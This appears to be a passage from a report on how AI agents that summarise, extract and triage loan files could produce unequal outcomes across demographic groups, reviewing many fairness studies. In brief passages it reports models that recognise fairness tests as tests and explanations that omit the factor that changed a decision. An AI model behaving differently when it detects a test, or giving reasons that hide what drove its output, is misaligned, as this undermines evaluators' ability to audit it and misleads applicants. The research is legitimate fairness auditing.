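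Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Two reviewers who each miss half of the misrouted files will together miss only a quarter if their errors are independent, but they may miss the same half if both work from the same misleading memo. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) models chains of fallible evaluators that share some biases, whereas earlier models assumed that errors at different screens were independent.

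The last term in the formula is easy to overestimate. Slow tracks usually contain riskier files, so a 25-point difference in approval rates does not show how much switching tracks would change a given file's chances. To measure that effect, a lender could send a few files to the other track at random, but it would also need records of the routing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes a process that lacks such records. Agency staff choose the keywords that select candidates before employers make the final hiring decisions. The staff keep no record of these choices, so nobody can check them afterwards.

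The same calculation applies to extraction errors. Suppose an agent misses some income for 6% of applicants in group B and 2% in group A, underwriters catch half of these errors, and each uncaught error lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. The resulting gap in approval rates is 4% × 0.5 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points. That is small for one kind of error, but an agent may make several kinds.

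### Why fair stages can add up to an unfair process

Even the worst case in the table has an impact ratio of 52.5 ÷ 60, or 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when an application has to pass several gates, the whole process can fail the rule even if each gate passes it. Suppose 1,000 people from each group enquire about a loan, and three gates in a row each let through 80% of group A and 72% of group B. The impact ratio at each gate is 0.9. After three gates, 512 people from group A remain and 373 from group B. The overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is below four-fifths, but a lender that tested each gate separately would not detect the failure.

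The gaps compound only if they run in the same direction, which they might well do if all three gates use the same language model or if each penalises irregular paperwork. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that even if each stage passes deserving applicants from different groups at nearly the same rate, the series as a whole may not. They also identified conditions under which it does.

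Exact equality at each component may not make the overall result fair either. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) mainly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances. Suppose two borrowers' finances justify a difference of at most 10 percentage points, and every lender meets the standard by giving one a 20% chance of a loan and the other 10%. If both apply to three lenders that decide independently, the first has a 48.8% chance of getting at least one loan and the second 27.1%, a difference of almost 22 points. Dwork and Ilvento list home loans among the cases where a person needs only one acceptance.

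Even within a single lender, stages that each treat groups equally can produce unequal outcomes together, because an applicant has to pass all of them. Suppose an agent marks half of each group's applications as complete, and a scoring model, tested separately on all the applications, approves half of each group. In group A, the same people might pass both stages, so half the group gets loans. In group B, people with complete applications might often have low scores, so only 20% of the group passes both. Neither test would reveal this gap, because neither measures how many people pass both stages.

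Lenders can avoid this mistake by testing each stage on the people who reach it. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proved that if every stage passes equal shares of the groups that reach it, the final shares are equal too. In the example, this test would show the scoring model approving all of group A's complete applications but only 40% of group B's. The theorem requires exact equality, so it does not contradict the result for the three gates at 0.9.

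Equal shares in the final selection do not guarantee equal shares at earlier stages. Emelianov and colleagues give the example of a bank that invites some business borrowers to an interview after reading their application forms, then chooses among those it has met. It could turn away too many people from one group at the first stage and make up for it at the second. When the researchers looked for the most accurate selection rule on three standard datasets, requiring equality only at the end sometimes produced very unequal early stages. That rule was up to 1.6 times as precise at picking good candidates as one requiring equality at every stage. In most cases, though, they could get close to equality at every stage without losing much precision.

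Triage raises a further problem if reviewers compare the files in a batch with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) studies processes in which one step selects a batch of people and the next scores them, and the scores may depend on who else is in the batch. An agent could put average applicants from group B in a batch with very strong ones, and average applicants from group A in a batch with weak ones. A reviewer who ranks each batch fairly will favour group A's average applicants. Dwork and Ilvento show that a lender who knows all the applicants in advance and can accept only a fixed number can keep a fair rule fair by considering them in random order.

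Systems of several language models can be similarly unpredictable. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models discuss cases and then predict people's income or credit risk. In one group, accuracy for men and women differed by at most 11.5 percentage points for any model alone, but by more than 13 points for the three together. Another group had a smaller difference than any of its members. Most combinations reduced bias slightly by most measures, but a few increased it by up to ten times. These models made the predictions themselves, with no human reviewer. Still, a lender that uses several agents to prepare a file would be unwise to test only the individual models.

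### When a later stage closes the gap

The mathematics does not show that preparatory work usually causes discrimination. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that a designer can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that parts of a fair system may look unfair in isolation. In the last row of the table, the agent sends more of group B to the slow track, where group B benefits because staff help people fix their applications.

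The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a machine learning model to pick out requests for Universal Credit advances that may be fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and claimants can request an advance on their first payment, which they repay later. The model refers risky requests to staff, who review the evidence and decide. It cannot refuse anyone itself.

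DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44. Staff then refused the older group's referred requests 0.58 times as often as the younger group's. This offset roughly two-thirds of the older group's excess referral rate, but older people were still about 1.6 times as likely to be referred and then refused an advance (2.80 × 0.58).

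The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model referred foreign nationals' payment requests to staff 2.27 times as often as those of UK nationals. Staff refused both groups' referred requests at about the same rate, so the difference in referrals carried through almost fully to refusals. The similar refusal rates might mean that the model was equally accurate for both groups, but DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refuse the payment. Its figures therefore do not separate real fraud from requests that the model and staff both wrongly flagged.

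DWP concluded that there were minimal concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always decides, but it promised to retrain the model to reduce the age and nationality gaps. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts refusals at about 2,300 a year, less than 0.2% of all applications. The median delay was one day for people whom staff approved after a referral.

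DWP also takes precautions that a lender might not. It does not show staff the model's risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral. It also mixes in some low-risk requests chosen at random, so that staff cannot assume every request they receive is suspicious. A lender could copy this for triage by hiding the agent's reasons for sending a file to the slow track. This would be harder for summaries, because the underwriter is supposed to read the memo.

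If a lender instead tried to close the gap by approving more people from group B at the final stage because of their race or sex, that would generally be disparate treatment under ECOA. It is safer for reviewers to close it by finding the income the agent missed, or the file it sent to the wrong queue, while the applicant is still waiting.

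## Whether models summarise and extract applicants' information differently by group

A copied income figure is either right or wrong, but two underwriters could write different memos about the same applicant and both be accurate. Researchers therefore usually test for bias by comparing a model's summaries of counterfactual pairs, which are versions of one text that differ only in the person's name, sex, age or ethnicity.

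### Comparing summaries of the same text

A lender could run this test on its own files by giving the agent one application twice, once under the name Brendan Walsh and once under the name Darnell Washington. It would then mask both summaries by replacing names, pronouns and other demographic words with neutral ones. Finally, a person or another model would read each summary and decide on the application. Without masking, that reader might react to the name, and the lender couldn't tell whether other differences between the summaries had affected the decision.

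The masked summaries might differ in content, for instance if only one mentions a missed payment, or in sentiment, which researchers usually score with software that rates text from negative to positive. These differences matter most to the applicant if they lead to different decisions. The lender also needs a baseline, because language models often word things differently when run twice on the same text. A difference between the summaries for Walsh and Washington means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs for Walsh.

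Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, developed early versions of several of these measures. They distinguished inclusion bias, where a person's group affects whether the summary mentions them, from hallucination bias, where the people a model invents come disproportionately from one group. They also showed why the source texts have to match across groups. In two standard collections of news articles, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male, so even a program that picked sentences at random could seem to favour men. Similarly, if applicants in one group have more overdrafts, accurate summaries of their loan files will mention overdrafts more often.

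Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles by changing names, pronouns and titles, then ran them through seven models, the newest of which were from Meta's Llama 2 family. A person's gender had almost no effect on whether the summary mentioned them. Race had little effit either, except in one older model that slightly favoured people with typically Black names. But the mid-sized Llama 2 model added 545 male names and 35 female names that were not in the articles, many of them belonging to politicians of the period. Steen and Markert warned against reading too much into the small effects on who was mentioned, because news articles usually put the important facts first, which makes them easy to summarise. Bank statements are not ordered by importance, so the result may not hold for them.

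### Biased decisions, unbiased summaries

The best evidence for the upstream limit comes from a study that tested the same models on both tasks. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, worked with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a set of 70 short requests for things such as a mortgage or a work visa, each with arguments on both sides. They wrote the requests in English and Dutch and varied the applicant's age, gender and background. Some versions stated the applicant's gender and background, while others only implied them with a name.

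In one part of the study, the models answered yes or no to 151,200 prompts. In the other, they summarised the requests in response to 176,400 prompts. A script then masked the demographic words in the summaries, and the researchers repeated the yes-or-no question using only the masked summaries.

Both models' direct decisions were biased, tending to favour women, younger people and African Americans. The largest gap arose when GPT-4o answered in Dutch and the prompt stated the person's background. Among requests without a near-certain answer, it was 19.5 percentage points more likely to answer yes for African Americans than for European Americans, though only 10 of the 70 requests were of this kind. Gaps were larger than average for financial requests, which is a reason not to let such models make lending decisions.

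Almost none of this remained when the decision was based on a masked summary. Huijzer and Chen compared each group with a reference person, a 65-year-old European-American man, for 64 comparisons across both models and languages. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. It concerned 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and the paper gives two different accounts of which version of the prompts produced it.

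This is encouraging, but the requests averaged only 120 words, which gives a model little to leave out. The analysis also compared averages, so it could have missed large changes in individual summaries if some helped a group and others hurt it.

### Care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used longer and more realistic texts. Social workers in a London local authority had written descriptions of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long. Rickman created matching male and female versions of 617 of them and had four models summarise each version at six maximum lengths.

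Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma showed many. Gemma used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document, while the matching summary for a man began by describing him. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The overall gaps were smaller than these examples suggest. Gemma used terms for physical health about 5% more often for men than for women, and terms for mental health about 8% more often.

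Very little of this came from invented details. Rickman looked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the original. Gemma had mostly left information out of the women's summaries. If a credit memo had similar omissions, an underwriter who checked it against the file would find every statement true.

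Vague summaries hurt people who need care, because councils allocate help by how serious a person's needs look. A credit applicant, however, might benefit if a memo turned three missed payments into "some past difficulties", but suffer if it turned the hospital stay that caused them into "personal circumstances". Rickman's results show that a model can describe otherwise identical men and women differently, but not which sex would benefit from this in a credit memo.

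### Résumés

Research on hiring provides more evidence about race. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise résumés with typically Black or White names and, in some versions, matching extracurricular activities. They compared features of the summaries such as tone and reading ease, after checking with human resources staff that these were reasonable stand-ins for what recruiters notice. They report meaningful differences in up to 20% of statistical tests for race and 3% for gender. These percentages are not the share of applicants affected, and they do not show how large the differences were.

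In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which parts of a summary change. They asked four models for four-sentence summaries of résumés. The first three sentences had to stick to facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the candidate's experience fitted the job. The researchers collected nearly a million summaries, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender.

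The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and average sentiment differed between groups by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the fourth sentence occasionally changed a lot, especially in the three open models. For one chief executive candidate, Llama mentioned "staff management" under a Black man's name but "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's, which describes a capacity rather than something the candidate has done.

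Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the candidates out of ten. When the models were given only the fourth sentence of each summary, the highest and lowest scores for a candidate's eight versions differed by at least two points in 14% of cases with one model and 21% with the other. The figures were 5% and 8% with the original résumés, and 6% and 8% with the full summaries, so including the factual sentences removed most of the extra variation.

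No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name altered it sharply, running the model twice with the same name also produced a large change. Much of the problem therefore looks more like arbitrariness than prejudice. An applicant could still do worse because of a name, but a lender that compared only group averages would not notice. This risk would be greater for a credit memo that ends with an overall assessment of the borrower than for one that only lists figures.

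A model's summary may repeat bias already in the documents. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five models used more words for warmth and fewer for agency (taking charge) when writing about women, mostly by repeating a contrast the researchers had put in the résumés, with words like "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely made a significant difference. A lending agent could likewise pass on a loan officer's description of one borrower as "cooperative" and another as "demanding".

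### Life stories

Some of the clearest racial differences come from much longer texts. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which Black and White Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. These descriptions averaged about 3,500 words. Three small open models summarised each one and listed the speaker's core values.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the speaker's race and gender and ran the models again. When the prompt identified a speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. One model listed hard work more often for White men and less often for White women. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the added sentence must have caused these shifts.

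Compared with the original interviews, the models' summaries increased the impression of competence most for White men. But White men and Black women had told different stories, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of race or gender as Rickman's does. Subbiah and colleagues also describe many of the shifts they measured as small. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the summaries of Black speakers, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of White speakers. They also found more gender stereotypes about men than about women. Eight interviews are too few for firm conclusions.

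The psychologists repeatedly noticed that the summaries left out painful events, such as the death of a speaker's brother. A bereavement or an illness is often the reason for a bad year in someone's credit history. A model that omits such events might therefore remove an applicant's best explanation, which would hurt any group whose members more often have bad years to explain.

### Why the results disagree

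The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Rickman gave Llama 3 and Gemma the same texts and used the same measures, and only Gemma treated men and women differently. But choosing Llama would not be enough to solve the problem for a lender, because a slightly later version of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, showed differences by race and gender on life stories and unstable wording on résumés.

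The task also matters, because models have few choices to make when they shorten a 120-word request and many more when they interpret a life story or judge a candidate. In Nghiem and colleagues' study, the evaluative sentence varied even though the factual sentences in the same response were stable.

The choice of metric can hide bias or create the appearance of it. Rickman used two sentiment programs whose scores barely correlated (0.09), and rejected a third because it rated the original texts differently when only the gender changed. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had models summarise medical studies and counted how many details about patients' ages survived. One model kept 95% of these details for studies of older adults but only 45% for studies of other adults, yet its scores on a standard measure of text similarity were almost the same for both groups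 (0.81 and 0.80). A lender that relied on such a measure would judge the two sets of summaries equally good.

Differences in model and task seem to explain most of the conflict between the studies. The problem with metrics mainly weakens the findings of little or no difference between groups, especially those based on average sentiment.

### From other fields to credit files

Care records are the closest of these texts to a credit file, because a professional reads the summary and then decides what someone gets. Résumés are fairly close, although most of these were synthetic or came from public collections, and other models did the scoring. News articles are a poor guide. All of these texts contain more prose than a typical consumer loan file, which is mostly numbers and forms, so the findings apply better to small-business memos and applicants' letters explaining a problem than to credit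 card applications. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

One recent study does use credit data. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) took 100 applicants whom a statistical model had classed as bad risks in a German dataset from the 1970s, along with similar samples from education and employment. They then asked five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, to explain each refusal in plain language. Some prompts stated the person's protected characteristics, such as sex and age, some left them out, and some swapped them.

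Van den Bulck and colleagues found two kinds of disparity. First, certain values in a person's data led the models to make plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. Second, when the prompt disclosed a protected characteristic, the models gave less explanation to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or wrote about them more negatively. Using a more faithful model eliminated the first disparity, and leaving out the characteristic mostly eliminated the second, but neither step fixed both.

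These explanations were written for applicants after a refusal, and the prompt told the model which three factors had mattered most. An agent that writes a memo before the decision has more freedom. Still, the result suggests that hiding names and dates of birth from an agent would not be enough. Writing style may also matter. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model stressed the risk of default when a loan application contained frequent grammatical errors, but the applicant's low debts when an application with the same finances was written in flawless English.

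### Errors in extraction

There is much less evidence about extraction. No published study appears to break down extraction errors on loan documents by the applicant's race, sex, age or national origin, or by name, language, document quality or type of income. Toles and colleagues showed that errors are common on synthetic bank statements, but they did not show which applicants such errors would affect.

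*Problem Solved?* (2025), which covers documents with complicated layouts, not loan files in particular, raises the possibility that a model could "correct" an uncommon name to a more common one, but does not measure how often this happens. In a loan file, the changed name might no longer match the applicant's identity document, and the lender might ask for more proof or suspect fraud.

Models could also make more errors with foreign-language documents, but the evidence is mixed. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes models' performance on long multilingual tables as poor. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, found that a second language sometimes helped. When software had merged two columns of text into one, the model could separate them more easily if they were in different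 languages.

The fiscal study notes that government accounts print totals, so software can check whether the extracted figures add up. Software can check a payslip the same way, because payslips usually show gross pay, deductions and net pay. A delivery driver's bank statement, however, may show dozens of small payments with no total for earnings. Even if an agent made as many mistakes on one document as on the other, the lender would catch more of them for the salaried applicant.

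An agent might also misread other kinds of income. A self-employed applicant's tax return lists sales, which an agent might mistake for profit. A foreign payslip might use a comma as the decimal mark. A benefit letter might state a weekly amount, and an agent that recorded $300 a week as $300 a month would understate that income by 77%. That error would be especially serious under ECOA, which specifically protects people who receive public assistance. A good current model might avoid all of these mistakes, but a lender cannot know without error rates for each type of income.

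### A missing second income

In the earlier example, the agent misses $1,000 of the $5,000 that an applicant with two jobs earns each month, which raises her recorded debt-to-income ratio from 40% to 50%, past the lender's 45% limit. If the agent also writes the memo, the underwriter may read that her ratio exceeds the limit, and the arithmetic will look correct.

In general, if a share *s* of someone's income is missing, the recorded ratio is:

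recorded ratio = true ratio ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%. Whether an error makes an applicant fail depends on how close she already is to the limit. This applicant would fail if more than about $556 of her monthly income were missed. If her debt payments were $1,500 a month instead of $2,000, the same $1,000 error would raise her ratio from 30% to 37.5%, and she would still pass.

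An underwriter might have excluded the second income anyway, since lenders often want evidence that it will last, but she can make that judgment about the applicant's circumstances only if the income appears in the file. An agent could also overstate the applicant's income. If it counted transfers from her own savings as wages, her ratio would look too low, and she might get a loan she could not afford.

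Changing the name on her file would not reveal the missing income, because the agent would overlook the second job under either name. To find such errors, the lender would have to check the agent's income figures separately for applicants with one job and applicants with several.

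## Whether models sort and assess applicants differently by group

No published study appears to test a lender's triage agent on real applications. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who asked language models to approve or refuse loans. Both tasks require a model to read the file and assess the applicant, so a bias that affects loan decisions could also affect how a model sorts applications into queues.

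The comparison between loan decisions and triage is imperfect. Developers train models to avoid discriminating in obvious places such as loan refusals, whereas a request to pick out files that need a closer look seems harmless. A triage agent may also have less information, because it can start before the credit report arrives. But unlike a model limited to "approve" or "deny", it can pass a doubtful case to a person. A lender should therefore test how a model sorts files even if its loan decisions look fair.

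### Real applications in different neighbourhoods

For their audit, Agarwal and colleagues took home loan applications from 2023 that lenders in five states had refused. Each home was in a neighbourhood where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers matched each neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area that had a similar income. They made a second version of each application, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and the percentage of its residents from minority groups.

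This produced 8,373 counterfactual pairs. Four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), judged both versions in each pair under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models received the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio, which compares the loan with the price of the home. They answered "approve" or "deny" and, for a denial, chose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report.

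When given no instruction about bias, Llama 3.1 denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often than the White-neighbourhood version in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points in New York, where the model denied 54.7% of the original applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the versions set in White neighbourhoods. The impact ratio for approvals there was about 0.69. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the gap was 12.0 points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral.

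If an agent sent files to a fast track with the same 12-point gap between groups, the triage formula would give a 3-point gap in approvals. This assumes that approval rates differ by 25 points between the two tracks and that reviewers make no corrections.

Several features of the audit limit how far its results apply to real lending. The models are small, and Agarwal and colleagues think lenders are more likely to use larger or proprietary ones. Real lenders had refused every application, so the sample contains no clearly strong applicants, for whom the neighbourhood might matter less. The prompts stated the minority share outright and left out the credit score. The researchers also used a chat format that at least three of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions.

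### How the model learns an applicant's race

Gaps tend to shrink when race is harder to detect. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real mortgage applications, adding invented credit scores and a line stating the applicant's race. The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve an application marked "Black" than the same one marked "White", and about 13 points less likely when the credit score was low.

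Slides of the same title by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report tests in which the applicant's name or city was the only clue to race. The approval gap was 1.3 points for names and a statistically insignificant 0.3 for cities. Interest rates still differed by 0.10 percentage points for names and 0.06 for cities, compared with 0.35 when the file stated race.

Giving a model more financial information can also narrow or widen the racial gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated applicants, stating each applicant's race. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only a credit score, it set rates that were on average 0.59 percentage points higher for Black applicants. When it also saw income, debts and other details, the gap fell to 0.05 points. For the larger Llama model, the added information raised the gap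 from 0.13 to 0.32 points.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, but it looks fair in two studies that signalled race only through names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. Each application included a credit score range. The study's main model, Google's Gemma 3, approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved 12 applicants only under the White name and 10 only under the Black one. The gaps were similarly small for Llama 3.1 8B and a mid-sized Qwen2.5.

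The other study, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), tested models on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In lending, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku showed a reliable difference by applicant name. The lending test used only 12 invented applicants, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the larger study.

The small size of the models therefore cannot fully explain the gaps Agarwal and colleagues found. The stated minority share and the missing credit score are more likely causes, and a triage agent might encounter either. If it works at the enquiry stage, it may have no credit report. It would not normally have the neighbourhood's minority share. With web access, it could look the figure up from the address, although a lender has little reason to allow this.

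Tests of newer models have also found little effect from names. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, on ten kinds of decision. Changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, below the 5% that the study treats as noise. Cues of authority, such as credentials, altered 5.8%, and changes in framing altered 5.0%. If an agent sorts files using another agent's summaries, the wording of those summaries may matter more than the applicant's name.

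Some apparent bias is a statistical artefact. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed scores, the average gaps are about 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* overlooked this when it compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. It found that the spread was about 2.4 times as large as the difference and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. Morla and colleagues corrected the error. A lender that compares several groups at once could easily make the same mistake.

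### Different reasons for the same denial

Approval rates can hide differences in how a model assesses applicants. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral denied the two versions of each application at almost the same rate, but it gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the White-neighbourhood version. It included "other" among the reasons for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions.

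The reason "Other" gives applicants nothing to fix or dispute. Some of the more specific reasons had no basis in the file. The finance version of Llama cited credit history for 52.6% of the applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the same applications when they were assigned to White neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical.

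The denial reasons about paperwork matter most for triage. Qwen2.5 called the application incomplete in 78.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 66.7% for the White-neighbourhood versions. Mistral gave unverifiable information as a reason about twice as often for Asian neighbourhoods in New York (29.0% against 14.0%). Both versions contained the same fields. A triage agent with this tendency could send more document requests to applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

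The models' reasons also only partly matched the lenders'. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons the model and the lender shared by the total number of distinct reasons they gave between them. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, where 1 would mean identical lists. For three of the four models, the overlap was usually slightly lower for the minority-neighbourhood version, which was the application the lender had actually refused.

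A model's explanation can also omit the detail that changed its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, based on one added sentence about their religious affiliation. When the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. An agent's stated reasons for sending a file to the slow track would probably not reveal this kind of bias, whichever group it favoured.

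### Telling the model to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues tried three ways of instructing the model not to discriminate. The first told it to comply with ECOA and make unbiased decisions. The second told it to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and other characteristics. The third told it to act as a fair lending examiner and warned that decisions influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

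| Model | No instruction | Comply with ECOA | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama for finance | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall, but it still left Llama 3.1 with a gap of 5.6 points and slightly widened Qwen2.5's. Telling the model to act as an examiner widened the gap for three of the four models.

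The instructions also changed the reasons the models cited. With no instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority-neighbourhood version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 with the instruction to comply with ECOA and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 when the models were told to ignore the neighbourhood. Under that last instruction, however, Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of its 15 combinations.

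Bowen and colleagues had much better results with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. They used a larger model and stated the applicant's race, which may be easier for a model to disregard than a figure about the neighbourhood. Morla and colleagues cite hiring research by Karvonen and Marks, who found that such instructions worked in simple tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail, as prompts built from real loan files would.

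Cook and Kazinnik worry that instructions may only mask bias, and propose changing the model's internal calculations instead. Their method adds a correction that counteracts the effect of race while the model processes the application. It reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by up to 70%. A lender could use this method only on a model whose internals it can access, which rules out most commercial services.

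### Ranking applications

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the closest test to triage because it had models put applications in order. It gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented files for hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine, with names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated each file's priority from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked it against three others.

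None of the 36 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant once Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. In lending, the models rated files with Black names 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale than those with White names, but with so many comparisons, this small difference could be due to chance.

The ranking result for lending is less conclusive than it looks. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 places or more, or roughly one group dropping a place in every eight rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to rule out a difference half that size, which an earlier study of charitable aid had found. They did this for hiring by collecting more data, but not for lending. They also used only 12 basic loan files, and names were the only clue to race.

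A file's position in the prompt affected its ranking at least as much as the name on it. The first file gained 0.11 places on average. This advantage is harmless if the order is random, but many lists are alphabetical, and surnames near the start of the alphabet are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. A lender can avoid the problem by shuffling the files.

The study also shows that a lender would learn very little from the simplest test of a ranking agent, which is to show it identical files under different names. The models ranked such files equally every time, but they did the same when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. That fell to 2% when the four files varied in quality, as real ones do. The ranking results above come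 from these more realistic sets.

Research on emergency medicine, where hospitals sort patients by urgency, has found larger effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises audits in which changing only the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. These figures include changes in both directions and probably some random variation. Another audit it describes found that models harmfully changed the priority of patients who were homeless or had a psychiatric history, but found no such effect for race, language or insurance.

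*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on patients with identical symptoms but different social and economic circumstances. All three changed the urgency in a protective direction, apparently because they made assumptions about patients' access to care. The effect persisted despite an instruction to avoid bias and rarely appeared in the models' explanations. When a ZIP code was the only clue, only Gemini Flash responded consistently. The same tendency could hurt loan applicants if an agent assumed poorer people needed more help and sent them to a slower queue.

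### Picking out files for further checks

Triage often involves narrower tasks than deciding who should come first, such as finding unexplained deposits and sending them to a specialist. Toles and colleagues tested a similar task in their mortgage benchmark. They added a bank transfer to an applicant's statement, varied the name of the person or company that sent it, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin.

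The models picked out 15.7% of transfers from senders with English names and 74.0% of otherwise identical transfers from senders with non-English names. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When the researchers spelled this last group of names in Latin letters, the rate was 52.9%. That is the most realistic figure for the group, because American bank statements usually print names in Latin letters.

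Gemini 3.1 Pro was evaluated both in this test and in the one by Vohra and Ravikiran. In this test, it picked out every transfer from a name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script and none from an English name. Fair loan rankings from a model evidently do not guarantee fair answers to every other question a lender might ask it while preparing a file. An applicant whose relatives or employer have foreign names could face more questions about where the money came from, even if the same model would have approved the loan.

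The question's wording encouraged some of these answers, because a transfer from someone with a foreign name could come from abroad, as could one from someone named John Smith. A lender would get more useful answers by asking for evidence of a foreign bank or currency.

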